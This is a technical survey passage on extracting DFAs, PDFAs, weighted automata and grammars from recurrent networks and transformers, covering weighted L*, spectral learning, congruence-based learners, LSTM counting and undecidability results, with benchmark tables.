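An extracted automaton can replace the network during verification. *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* describes a procedure that learns a DFA from a network and runs a model checker on the DFA. The property being checked guides the learning from the start, so the learner doesn't have to reproduce the whole network first.

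If the model checker finds a word that violates the property, running the network on this word shows whether the violation is real. A word that turns out not to be a real violation is a counterexample for L*. If the violation is real, the automaton can help to find related errors. When the word's path through the automaton contains a loop, going round the loop any number of times gives a family of words that can also be tested on the network. Such families hint at the underlying fault. The procedure also finds short violations quickly.

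Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, learn only the set of words that the network accepts and a given property forbids. To answer a membership query about this set, they run the network on the word and check the word against the property. If the learner returns an automaton that accepts nothing, there is a proven bound on the probability that the network violates the property. Any other automaton approximately describes the network's errors.

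As with any random test, the bound can be correct even when the tester misses violations on words it rarely samples, such as deeply nested ones.

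## Extraction of weighted automata from language models

An acceptor network outputs yes or no for every query, so L* can use its outputs directly. A language model instead outputs a probability for every possible next token. One can turn these probabilities into yes or no with a threshold, as Weiss and colleagues did for their bracket model, but this discards most of the information.

L* can work with more than two kinds of answer, so if a language model had only finitely many next-token distributions, the learner could treat each one as a separate answer and otherwise run unchanged. But an RNN can reach a slightly different hidden vector, and so return a slightly different distribution, after every prefix. Suppose an automaton gives the letter *a* a probability of 0.665 whenever the counts of *a*'s and *b*'s are both even. A network trained on its output might return 0.664 after the empty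 word, 0.667 after *aa* and 0.665 after *abab*. The rows of L*'s table would almost never repeat, so it would create a new state for nearly every prefix and never close the table.

### Weighted L*

*Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) adapts L* to ignore small differences. The resulting algorithm, weighted L*, produces a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA). A PDFA moves between states like a DFA, but each state has a next-token distribution instead of an accept or reject label.

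The entry for prefix u and suffix v is the probability of the last token of uv, given everything before it. In row u, column b contains the probability that b follows u, and column ab contains the probability that b follows ua. The table starts with one column for each token and one for the end of the word, so every row contains a complete next-token distribution.

Probabilities of whole words would not work here because they shrink towards zero as words get longer. If no token ever has a probability above 0.7, a word of 30 tokens has a probability of at most about 0.00002, and any reasonable tolerance would make all long words indistinguishable. The probability of a single token doesn't shrink with word length.

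Two rows count as equal if their entries differ by at most t in every column. Weiss and colleagues call the largest difference between two distributions their "total variation distance", but this term normally means half the sum of the absolute differences. The two measures can differ greatly when there are many tokens. If one distribution is uniform over 30 tokens and another over 30 different tokens, the largest difference is only 0.033, while the total variation distance is 1, the highest possible value. With a tolerance of t = 0.1, these distributions would count as equal.

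### Repairing the groups

Equality within a tolerance is not transitive. With t = 0.1, the number 0.5 equals 0.6 and 0.6 equals 0.7, but 0.5 doesn't equal 0.7. The rows therefore don't fall into natural groups, and the learner has to decide which ones to put together. The groups must meet two conditions:

- Any two rows in a group are equal within t.
- For each token, all the prefixes in a group lead to the same group, as far as the table contains their continuations.

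Weiss and colleagues first group the rows with a standard clustering algorithm, which can put two distant rows in the same group if a chain of close rows connects them. They then split groups until the second condition holds, split them further until the first holds, and finally split them again to restore the second. This last step can't break the first condition, because any part of a group of mutually equal rows still consists of mutually equal rows. The process always ends, since putting every prefix in its own group meets both conditions.

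In their worked example, t is 0.1, and the table looks like this after two counterexamples:

| Prefix | aa | ba | a | b | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| ε | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| aa | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| bb | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The rows of ε, aa and b each equal the row of aaa within the tolerance, so the clustering puts these four prefixes in one group and a and bb in another. But adding an a to ε gives a prefix in the second group, while adding an a to aa gives aaa, which is in the first, so the learner separates ε from the rest. Of the remaining three, aa and b differ by 0.2 in the column ba, so the learner separates b as well. The resulting PDFA has four states, one for ε, one for b, one for a and bb, and one for aa and aaa. It differs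 from the target, which has several states with distributions within 0.1 of each other, but no counterexample exists at this tolerance.

Each state's distribution is an average over the prefixes in its group, weighted by each prefix's probability. If the table doesn't show where a token leads, the learner picks a group with similar rows.

### Stopping early

The extraction can take a very long time, so the user may limit the running time or the size of the table. Weiss and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns a valid PDFA whenever it stops, and that after every prefix in the upper part of the table, the automaton's probability for each next token is within t of the network's. For each of these prefixes, the table also contains all of its own prefixes, so reading it leads the automaton to that prefix's own group. All distributions in the group are within t of one another, so their average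 is also within t of each. The set of prefixes with this guarantee keeps growing as long as the algorithm runs.

The guarantee covers only the prefixes in the table and only one token at a time. If the network gives each token of a word probability 0.5 and the automaton gives it 0.6, every prediction is within a tolerance of 0.1. But for a 20-token word, the automaton's probability is about 38 times the network's.

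The tolerance also weakens the bound on the size of the table. In L*, every new suffix increases the number of different rows, so there are never more suffixes than states. With a tolerance, a new suffix may separate two rows while both still match a third. The proven bound on the number of suffixes therefore grows with the square of the number of prefixes, and is about 12.5 million for 5,000 prefixes.

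Much of a table could describe contexts that rarely occur. A network rarely learns to give an impossible token a probability of exactly 0, and training never shaped the states that follow such a token. Weiss and colleagues therefore usually left out prefixes whose last token had a probability below 0.01, and similarly unlikely suffixes. They answered equivalence queries by sampling up to 500 sequences from the network and from the hypothesis, and comparing the two models after every prefix of each sample.

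### The spectral route

Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, had taken a different approach that needs no equivalence queries. They choose a set of prefixes and suffixes, query the network on every combination, and apply the spectral formulas to the resulting Hankel blocks. Because the entries come directly from the network, they have no sampling error, unlike estimates from word counts. The remaining noise comes from the network's deviations from any small weighted automaton.

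The method draws random words and adds all their beginnings to the set of prefixes and all their endings to the set of suffixes. It computes a word's probability by multiplying the network's probabilities for the word's tokens and for the end marker. It needs neither training data nor hidden vectors, and it works for any system that assigns numbers to words.

The extraction method was tested on GRU networks trained on 48 artificial problems from PAutomaC, a 2012 competition, and on two real datasets, one of English verbs spelled letter by letter and one of fuel consumption in trucks. The PAutomaC data came from probabilistic automata and hidden Markov models with 6 to 73 states. With the best settings, the extracted automaton's perplexity was close to the network's on all but two of the artificial problems, even when the network had learned its problem poorly.

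The next-symbol predictions varied more in quality. Ayache and colleagues measured them with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). This measure adds up the probabilities the network gives to the automaton's top five symbols, with less weight further down the list, and divides by the best possible total, so a perfect score is 1. On the competition's test words, the best automata scored above 0.9 on 28 of the 47 artificial problems listed, but below 0.8 on 12. On one problem the score was only 0.54, although the automaton's perplexity was slightly better than the network's.

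Part of the explanation may be that spectral automata can assign negative values to words. Ayache and colleagues replaced these values with 10⁻³⁰ to compute the perplexity. On the problem with the score of 0.54, 37% of the test words had negative values. On the truck data, over 40% did at high ranks, yet the perplexity stayed close to the best possible value. They infer that the network gave these words extremely low probabilities, in which case replacing a negative value with almost zero does little harm.

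The user sets the automaton's level of detail by choosing the rank. On the three datasets where perplexity was plotted against rank, about 25 states were nearly enough. But even a small weighted automaton can be hard to read, because it is in a weighted mixture of states at any time, while a PDFA is always in exactly one.

### Using hidden states to find counterexamples

In *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2019) reintroduced equivalence queries. They used a noise-tolerant version of L* for weighted automata, which ignores small singular values when deciding whether a row is new. To find counterexamples, they looked at the network's hidden vectors.

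In the extraction of DFAs, a partition assigned each hidden vector to a cell that corresponded to a single state. The state of a weighted automaton is itself a vector, so Okudono and colleagues used regression to learn a function that maps hidden vectors to the automaton's state vectors. The search for a counterexample uses this function as a map of where it has already looked:

1. Take the most promising word from a queue, starting with the empty word.
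2. If the outputs of the network and the automaton differ by at least 0.05, return the word as a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, update the regression if it is inconsistent with the words examined so far.
4. If at most M earlier words lie close to this one on the map, add its one-letter extensions to the queue. Extensions of words in less explored regions get priority.

The search need not end, so they stopped it when the most promising word was longer than any that could occur in training.

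They trained LSTMs to imitate random weighted automata with 10 to 20 states and compared the method with a simple search that tries words in order of length. When the training words were uniformly random, the map made little difference to accuracy. With M = 5, the mean squared error was 0.00044 after an average of about 6,400 seconds, against 0.00042 for the largest simple search, which took about as long. When certain patterns never occurred in training, the map helped, and M = 2 gave the most accurate automata, probably because a small M keeps the search away from words on which the network's behaviour is arbitrary.

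They also trained an LSTM on a function that no weighted automaton can compute. Its value is 0 if the parentheses in a word are unbalanced and 1 − (1/2)^N if they are balanced with depth N. The automata handled parentheses up to depth 1 with M = 5 and up to depth 2 with M = 15.

The automata extracted in the first experiment ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks, even though only the networks used a graphics processor. Okudono and colleagues suggest using such automata on small devices as replacements that need less computation.

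### Networks that are weighted automata

Weighted automata compute the same functions as second-order RNNs with linear activation when the inputs are letters, so a weighted automaton can describe such a network exactly. Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2018) proved this equivalence in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*.

For each letter a, a second-order network multiplies its hidden state by a separate matrix A_a, then usually applies a nonlinear function. If the activation is linear instead, the hidden state after a word w is the initial vector α times A_w, the product of the matrices of the word's letters. A linear output layer multiplies this by a final vector β, which gives αA_wβ, the value a weighted automaton assigns to w. Conversely, the matrices of any weighted automaton can serve as the weights of such a network.

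The spectral method can therefore learn these networks, and its result is guaranteed to converge to the right function as the amount of data grows. This result isn't trivial, because a recurrent network multiplies the same matrices together many times, whereas a feed-forward network with linear activation reduces to linear regression. *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2020) extends the method to inputs that are vectors of real numbers instead of letters.

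LSTMs and GRUs are nonlinear, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Experiments are needed to determine how well a weighted automaton can approximate one.

### Ten networks from a prediction contest

Weiss and colleagues compared weighted L* with the spectral method of Ayache and colleagues on ten LSTMs. They trained the LSTMs on data from SPiCe, a 2016 contest in predicting the next symbol of a sequence. The data came from hidden Markov models, natural language, software and biology.

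They also included two methods that learn from samples of the network's output, and gave both five million samples. An n-gram model, with n up to 6, predicts the next token from the last n − 1 tokens, using their counts in the sample. ALERGIA builds a PDFA by merging states with similar statistics.

The table gives the word error rate, the share of predictions where the extracted model's most likely next token differs from the network's. For the spectral method and the n-grams, it shows the best result over all the ranks and values of n tested.

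| SPiCe problem | Tokens | Weighted L* | States in weighted L* | Spectral | n-grams | ALERGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.084 | 4,988 | 0.053 | 0.096 | 0.353 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.093 | 152 | 0.319 | 0.337 | 0.376 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.080 | 962 | 0.263 | 0.278 | 0.419 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.327 | 675 | 0.466 | 0.460 | 0.679 |
| 4 | 33 | 0.301 | 4,999 | 0.453 | 0.099 | 0.639 |
| 6 | 60 | 0.593 | 5,000 | 0.705 | 0.285 | 0.687 |
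| 7 | 20 | 0.626 | 4,996 | 0.801 | 0.441 | 0.735 |
| 9 | 11 | 0.503 | 4,992 | 0.303 | 0.123 | 0.501 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.651 | 4,987 | 0.845 | 0.348 | 0.810 |
| 14 | 27 | 0.442 | 4,999 | 0.531 | 0.079 | 0.641 |

Weighted L* had the lowest error on three problems, the spectral method on one and n-grams on six. On each problem, the method with the lowest error also had the best NDCG.

Weighted L* performed best on problems 1 to 3, but with adjusted settings. Weiss and colleagues switched off the threshold for unlikely suffixes on all three problems, and on problem 1 they also switched off the threshold for prefixes and halved the tolerance to 0.05. With the default tolerance of 0.1 and both thresholds on, the algorithm accepted a single-state automaton with an error of 0.376 on problem 1. They recommend starting with a large tolerance and reducing it if the algorithm finishes too quickly. This advice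 is practical, but the user has to judge what "too quickly" means.

On the other seven problems, weighted L* reached its limit of 5,000 prefixes. Nearly every prefix in these tables became its own state, so the algorithm grouped almost no prefixes together.

An n-gram model is itself a PDFA whose states are the possible windows of n − 1 tokens, so the results don't show that PDFAs are too weak for such data. On the six problems where n-grams did best, the best n-gram models had between about 45,000 and 187,000 table entries. A good PDFA therefore existed for each of these networks, but it was probably far larger than anything weighted L* could build within its limit. Counting windows in a sample was fast enough to build these models in 0.7 to 1 hour, about as long as most of the weighted L* runs took.

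For natural text, this suggests that such networks' predictions depend mostly on the most recent tokens, and that the number of relevant contexts is large. A table of recent tokens is then hard to outperform. Extraction could still reveal longer-range structure, but a learner first has to build a state for each of the many local contexts.

Large vocabularies also make extraction harder. *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) reports that automata extracted from networks for natural-language tasks have sparse transitions, because a finite set of sentences covers only a small fraction of the possible state-word combinations. Its extraction method includes a step that fills in missing transitions.

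### Languages that need a long memory

A fixed-length window fails when the prediction depends on the whole history. Weiss and colleagues built three PDFAs where this happens and trained an LSTM on each. The first cycles through nine states, whatever tokens it reads, and the second through five. The third has the four states of the even-even automaton.

| Language | Weighted L*: error | Weighted L*: states | Spectral: error | Spectral: rank | n-grams: error | ALERGIA: error |
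|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nine-state cycle | 0.000 | 9 | 0.000 | 80 | 0.129 | 0.004 |
| five-state cycle | 0.000 | 5 | 0.002 | 49 | 0.120 | 0.023 |
| even-even | 0.000 | 4 | 0.000 | 44 | 0.189 | 0.020 |

Weighted L* recovered the exact structure of all three in 15 to 73 seconds. The spectral method predicted almost as well but used many more states. Weighted L* also recovered the exact structure from LSTMs trained on probabilistic versions of the seven Tomita languages, in about a minute each.

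The even-even extraction succeeded only narrowly. In this PDFA, three states give one token probability 0.525 and the other 0.425, and the fourth state swaps the two numbers. They differ by exactly 0.1, the tolerance that Weiss and colleagues used. If the network had learned these numbers perfectly, a one-state automaton would have been within tolerance everywhere. The algorithm presumably found four states because the network's probabilities differed slightly from the true values.

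### Exact comparison

Pasti and colleagues avoid the tolerance because their algorithm for deterministic weighted automata groups only rows that are exact multiples of each other. For probabilities of whole words, this is the same as comparing conditional probabilities. If each continuation is as likely after u as after u', the rows differ only by a constant factor, the ratio of the probabilities of reaching u and u'. The algorithm removes this factor by dividing each row by the sum of its entries.

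This relation is transitive, so the groups need no repair. The running time is at most of order n⁵m²k² for n states, counterexamples of up to m letters and an alphabet of k letters. On a trained network, however, the rows would again almost never match. Pasti and colleagues acknowledge that in practice one may have to learn a simplified version of a language model instead.

### Classes instead of a tolerance

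Another way to simplify a model is to sort distributions into fixed classes before comparing them. Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2023), in *A Congruence-based Approach to Active Automata Learning from Neural Language Models*, let the user choose what makes two distributions equivalent:

- Under quantization, one divides the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals. Two distributions are equivalent if they put each token's probability in the same interval.
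- Under ranking, they are equivalent if they put the tokens in the same order.
- Under top-r, they are equivalent if the same r tokens are the most likely.

Two prefixes then belong to the same state if their distributions are equivalent after every continuation. This relation is transitive, so each prefix belongs to exactly one state and no clustering is needed. The relation also still holds when the same letter is appended to both prefixes, which makes it a congruence, like the relation between prefixes with the same residual.

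The choice of equivalence should depend on what the model is for. For example, some systems detect anomalies by checking whether each symbol in a log is among the r most likely ones. Two models that are equivalent under top-r will flag the same sequences, even if their probabilities differ.

Mayr and colleagues illustrate the effect with a five-state PDFA. Under ranking, two states merge, leaving four. If only the most likely token matters, three remain. Quantization into two intervals puts the five distributions into two classes, but all five states remain separate because, for every pair of states, some continuation leads to distributions in different classes.

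Their learner uses a discrimination tree whose nodes can have many branches, one for each class of distributions. It answers equivalence queries with Angluin's random test, so the usual error guarantee applies.

Fixed classes can separate nearly equal probabilities, a drawback that Weiss and colleagues pointed out in 2019 when they decided against quantization. With two intervals, 0.499 and 0.501 are in different classes, although 0.01 and 0.49 are in the same one. A network whose probabilities vary slightly around a boundary could therefore produce many spurious states. Quantization still limits the error, since equivalent distributions differ by at most 1/κ for any token.

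*Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* shows that using a tolerance causes a deeper problem than arbitrary groups. Its example is a language model over a single letter a, where the probability of another a after n letters is 0.4 for certain values of n and 0.6 for all others. The gaps between the values that give 0.4 keep growing, so the pattern never repeats.

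Suppose a language model gives a probability of either 0.4 or 0.6 at each step, in a pattern that never repeats. With a tolerance of 0.15, a one-state automaton that always gives 0.5 is an acceptable approximation. But 0.4 and 0.6 differ by more than the tolerance, and because the pattern never repeats, infinitely many prefixes are distinguishable. Weighted L* groups only prefixes whose rows are equal within the tolerance, so each of its states gives 0.4 or 0.6 and never 0.5. Any finite automaton of this kind eventually repeats itself and is then wrong by 0.2 somewhere, so with an exact teacher the algorithm would never finish.

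This can't happen with a congruence. A finite automaton equivalent to the model exists exactly when the prefixes fall into finitely many classes, which is also exactly when the learner finishes. If the classes separate 0.4 from 0.6, the learner doesn't finish on this example either, but in that case no finite automaton would be acceptable.

### Constrained language models

Large language models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens, far too many for the methods above. Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) reduced the problem in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* by extracting only the model's behaviour within a small set of permitted texts. An automaton specifies which phrases may come next at each point, and all other phrases get probability 0. Users often restrict a model further by sampling only from the most likely options.

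Restricting which symbols a language model can generate at each step changes the model in ways that are easy to overlook. In one example, a small PDFA produces a finite word with probability 1. If only the two most likely symbols are allowed at each step, the word can no longer end at one of the states, and the probability of producing a finite word drops to 0.3.

The zeros also create useless states, because an ordinary learner would distinguish between impossible prefixes even though the model's predictions after them are meaningless. Carrasco and colleagues put all impossible prefixes in one class and compare possible ones only on continuations that can follow both. Their learner, Omit-Zero, never queries the impossible ones. On random PDFAs with about 1,000 states, ten letters and many zero probabilities, it was about 24 times as fast as the earlier tree-based learner and about 3 times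 as fast as a version in which the teacher filtered out impossible words.

They used it to study bias in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Each permitted text was "The man was trained in" or "The woman was trained in" followed by one of ten fields, such as medicine, art or engineering. The extracted automaton shows which fields GPT-2 makes more likely after each opening.

The probabilities varied considerably depending on whether the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, was set to add a space before a word. With the space, "medicine" is a single token, but without it the word becomes "med", "ic" and "ine", and its probability is the product of three predictions. The extraction therefore describes the model together with its tokenizer settings, so a difference between "man" and "woman" under one setting may not hold under another.

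## Networks that finite automata cannot match

An extraction can fail because the learner is too slow, because its tests are too weak, or because no automaton of the chosen kind matches the network. L* finishes only if the target has finitely many residuals, and a network that counts can have infinitely many.

### Counting

The standard example is aⁿbⁿ, the language of words with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. It has a different residual for each number of a's, so no DFA recognises it, but a machine with one counter does. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) describe one with three states in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*. It adds 1 to the counter for each a and subtracts 1 for each b. The machine is in the first state while it reads a's and in the second while it reads b's. If an a follows a b, it moves to the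 third state, stays there and rejects the word. It accepts if it ends in the second state with the counter at zero.

An LSTM can implement such a counter. It updates each entry c of its cell state to f × c + i × c̃, where the gates f and i lie between 0 and 1 and the proposal c̃ lies between −1 and 1. With f = i = 1, a proposal of 1 adds one to the entry and a proposal of −1 subtracts one. With f = 1 and i = 0, the entry stays the same. These values are all at the ends of their ranges, which training can approach easily.

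A GRU instead updates each entry h of its hidden state to z × h + (1 − z) × h̃. This is a weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1, so the entry stays in that range. At any fixed precision, the range contains finitely many values, so the GRU has finitely many states. The same is true of Elman networks with tanh. *A Survey of Neural Networks and Formal Languages* (2020) states that, at finite precision, GRUs and simple recurrent networks recognise exactly the regular languages, while LSTMs can do at least as much as simple counter machines.

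These results treat the LSTM's counter as unbounded. On a real computer, a 32-bit floating-point number can't go past 2^24 in steps of 1, so some DFA can match the LSTM too, though it could need more than 16 million states.

Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with 10 hidden units, on aⁿbⁿ with n up to 100. The LSTM classified these words well up to n = 256. The GRU accepted words with one b too many once n exceeded 38, well within its training range, and stopped accepting aⁿbⁿ above n = 198. On 1,000 test words with equal or nearly equal counts, the LSTM's accuracy was 100% and the GRU's was 87.0%. On aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which requires two counters, the accuracies were 98.6% and 86.9%. Plots of the LSTM's cell state showed particular entries rising and falling as counters, while the GRU had no clear equivalent. *Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018) also found, in separate experiments,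 that GRUs count less well than LSTMs.

The LSTM's counter is slightly inaccurate because its gates never quite reach 0 or 1. If each b subtracts 0.002 less than each a added, the counter is off by half a step at around n = 250, and n + 1 b's bring it closer to zero than n b's do. The trained LSTM failed in this way, accepting aⁿbⁿ⁺¹ instead of aⁿbⁿ.

A DFA must be large to match the LSTM even on the range where the LSTM is correct. To accept aⁿbⁿ for n from 1 to 256 and nothing else, it needs 514 states: 257 for the number of a's so far, 256 for the number of b's still missing, and one for rejection.

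### Reading a grammar from the hypotheses

A context-free grammar can describe aⁿbⁿ with two rules, S → ab and S → aSb. Starting from S, one applies S → aSb any number of times and then S → ab once.

L* can't output such a grammar, but its hypotheses can help in finding one. On balanced parentheses, for instance, successive hypotheses handled deeper and deeper nesting. Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, look for the rule that leads from each hypothesis to the next.

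An ideal sequence for aⁿbⁿ starts with an automaton that accepts only ab. The next one also accepts aabb, the one after that also aaabbb, and so on. Each automaton contains the previous one plus a new path for ab, attached at the state between the previous a and b. The algorithm traces two consecutive automata in parallel, marks the new states and transitions, and identifies the small automaton they form, which Yellin and Weiss call a pattern. It then finds the older pattern that the new one is attached to and records a rule, in this case that another ab may go inside any ab. Finally, it turns the rules into a grammar. If a minimal set of such rules generates the sequence, the algorithm provably finds that set.

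Real sequences are messier because networks make mistakes and L* may add several patterns at the same time. The algorithm therefore ignores patterns that appear only once.

Yellin and Weiss tested the method on 15 languages, using two-layer LSTMs with 10 hidden units, each trained on words sampled from a grammar. They inspected the extracted grammars themselves and judged ten correct, one nearly correct and four wrong. For aⁿbⁿ, L* produced 18 automata, and the method identified the same pattern as the new one 16 times. The method also recovered the grammar for balanced words with four kinds of brackets.

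Three of the four failures involved alternatives, such as "ab or cd". L* tended to add the alternatives in different rounds, and the algorithm couldn't combine the two steps into one rule. In the fourth, the extracted automata required a neutral letter between every pair of brackets, and Yellin and Weiss couldn't identify why.

They judged each grammar against the intended language, not against the network. This suits their aim of finding a rule that still works at depths where the network fails. But a grammar judged "correct" this way may disagree with the network on deeply nested words. It is a hypothesis about the rule that the network approximates, so anyone verifying the network itself still has to check where the two differ.

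### Learning trees instead of words

Barbot, Bollig and colleagues adapt the learner itself in *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning* (2021). They consider visibly pushdown languages, in which each letter always opens a bracket, always closes one, or always does neither. A program can therefore determine the nesting of a well-matched word from its letters and draw it as a tree without any queries.

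A tree automaton starts at the leaves and computes a state for each subtree from the states of its parts. Since the tree records which brackets belong together, finitely many states can be enough even when the language of words isn't regular. L* can be adapted to learn tree automata by using trees as the rows of its table and contexts (trees with a hole) as the columns. To fill a cell, the learner puts the row's tree into the column's hole, reads off the resulting word and runs the network on it.

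For equivalence queries, Barbot and colleagues combined random sampling with A* search, which explores the most promising candidates first. They reported good preliminary results on recurrent networks from earlier work. In a discussion of the paper, they said they hadn't yet compared the method with algorithms that learn pushdown automata directly, which may need fewer queries. They also noted that palindromes are not a visibly pushdown language. The same letter would have to open a bracket in the first half of a palindrome and close one in the second.

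da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, point out two limitations. The A* search uses a recurrent network's hidden state, so it doesn't work for transformers. More seriously, the learner records "no" for every ill-matched word without running the network. If the network accepts ")(", the extracted grammar can't show it.

They replaced the search with random trees, using Angluin's formula for the number of tests. They also added a detector that runs the network on the ill-matched words the learner encounters. A single accepted word proves that no visibly pushdown grammar with the same letter roles matches the network. They then built a hybrid learner that records the network's answers on these words in its table, so that its tree automaton also describes how the network treats ill-matched words.

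The two learners behaved identically on 15 targets that were visibly pushdown by construction, and these targets rejected all 24,228 ill-matched queries. The other targets were two artificial languages and a transformer trained on balanced parentheses. In the table, "original" means the learner that records "no", with the detector running alongside it.

| Target | Learner | States | Membership queries | Ill-matched queries | Accepted |
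|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| every word | original | 2 | 1,117 | 684 | 684 |
| every word | hybrid | 21 | 45,051 | 33,478 | 33,478 |
| balanced words, with or without an extra ")" in front | original | 2 | 1,209 | 708 | 134 |
| balanced words, with or without an extra ")" in front | hybrid | 12 | 13,491 | 8,576 | 1,777 |
| transformer | original | 2 | 136 | 78 | 33 |
| transformer | hybrid | 53 | 13,594 | 12,001 | 9,535 |

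The original learner extracted exactly the two-rule grammar for balanced parentheses from the transformer. This result alone would wrongly suggest that the transformer had learned the language perfectly. The transformer also accepted thousands of unbalanced inputs, some with too many opening parentheses and some with too many closing ones. The share accepted, 79% for the hybrid learner, is not an error rate, because the learner's progress determined which words it tried.

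The grammars from the two learners agreed on every well-matched word in a random sample, though da Silva and Yovine have no proof that the grammars agree on all such words. The hybrid grammar for the transformer was also hard to read. It had 259 rules, most of them unreachable or duplicates.

### Transformers

A transformer processes all its input symbols together and has no hidden state that it updates from one symbol to the next. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, construct a substitute for models like BERT, which place a special marker before the input and classify the whole input from the marker's vector in the last layer. They treat this vector as the state after a given prefix and train a recurrent model to imitate how the vector changes when the prefix grows by one symbol. They then apply the L* method of Weiss and colleagues to the recurrent model.

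They compare the transformer, the recurrent model and the DFA by consistency rate, the share of words in a dataset to which two classifiers give the same label. High agreement at both steps limits the overall error. If the recurrent model agrees with the transformer on 98% of the words and with the DFA on 98% of the same words, the transformer and the DFA agree on at least 96%. But the search for counterexamples examines only the recurrent model. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* objects that the resulting DFA matches the recurrent model, not the transformer, and that this intermediate step is unnecessary. A transformer that recognises a regular language must already distinguish the language's states in some form.

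The objection seems right to me as a matter of definition. A transformer always classifies a given word the same way, so its residuals are as well defined as those of an RNN.

 Membership queries need nothing more than these verdicts.

The TAYSIR competition of spring 2023 tested extraction on both kinds of network. Participants had to extract simpler models from networks trained on artificial and real-world sequences (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023, *TAYSIR Competition*). In one track they had to reproduce a network's yes-or-no classifications, and in the other the probability that a language model gives to a whole sequence.

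Muškardin and colleagues won with a black-box method that works the same way for recurrent networks and transformers. The runners-up, Garat, Iturbide and colleagues, also used active learning, with DFAs for the first track and PDFAs for the second. The competition measured how closely a model reproduced a network's outputs, so it didn't test whether anything inside the network corresponded to the model's states.

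### Tests against a known machine

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) addressed that question with transformers trained on the output of a known hidden Markov model with four hidden states and six symbols. The task had three versions with the same transition probabilities, in which the symbols revealed the current state clearly, partly or barely. The five small transformers trained on each version all learned to predict almost as well as possible, with a loss within 0.02 nats (0.03 bits) per symbol of the optimum.

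The extraction used k-means to sort the transformer's internal vectors into four groups, matched the groups to the hidden states, and counted how often one group followed another. The table shows how far the recovered transition probabilities were from the true ones, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. The last column shows the same measure with the group labels shuffled.

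| Symbols reveal the state | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| partly | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the clear version, a transformer with random weights gave almost the same result as a trained one. The recovered machine was accurate, but its accuracy was not evidence that the transformer had learned anything, because the symbols themselves carry most of the information. Training made a measurable difference only in the middle version.

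A further test changed the transformer's internal vectors to see whether the groups affect its predictions. If they do, replacing a vector with the centre of a group should make the transformer predict as if the HMM were in the corresponding state. In the clear version, using the centre of the right group reduced the divergence from the right prediction from 0.785 to 0.323, while using the centre of a wrong group raised it to 0.938. The effect was weaker in the middle version. When the symbols barely revealed the state, the right group's centre no longer did better than a wrong one's.

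The transformers in the last version may have learned well despite the failure. An optimal predictor can't determine the hidden state, so it has to track the probability of each possible state. These probabilities can take infinitely many values even though the machine that generated the data has four states, so four groups describe a good predictor poorly.

### The limits of exact comparison

Could an algorithm at least decide whether a given automaton matches a given network? Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that in general it can't. Their theorem concerns language models with these properties:

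- The network has a single hidden layer and updates it by h ← ReLU(Wh + w_a), where w_a is a vector for the current symbol a and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0.
- All weights are rational numbers, and the arithmetic is exact.
- The output layer turns scores into next-symbol probabilities with powers of 2 instead of the usual powers of e.
- The value of a word is the product of these probabilities, including that of the end marker. The values of all words need not add up to 1.

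For this class, no algorithm can decide whether a network is equivalent to a given PDFA, probabilistic automaton or weighted automaton. No algorithm can compute the distance between them either, since equivalence means a distance of zero. Equivalence over a finite set of words is decidable but EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time.

The proof relies on a construction by Siegelmann and Sontag in which one hidden unit stores a whole stack of bits as a fraction in base 4. Two stacks are enough to simulate any computer program, so the questions about programs that no algorithm can answer also arise for these networks. The construction needs unlimited precision, and Weiss and colleagues note that a 32-bit number can hold only about 15 bits of a stack. A network on real hardware has finitely many states, so equivalence is decidable in principle, but 100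 hidden units of 32 bits each allow up to 2^3200 states.

Marzouk and de la Higuera also have a positive result for networks whose word probabilities do add up to 1. For any computable activation function, an algorithm can approximate the largest difference between the probabilities that the network and the automaton assign to any single word. This is possible because one can list words until both models have less than ε of their probability left, and no remaining word can then differ by more than ε. However, this distance can be small even when the models have no word in common. Two models that are uniform over separate sets of 1,000 words differ by only 0.001 on any word.

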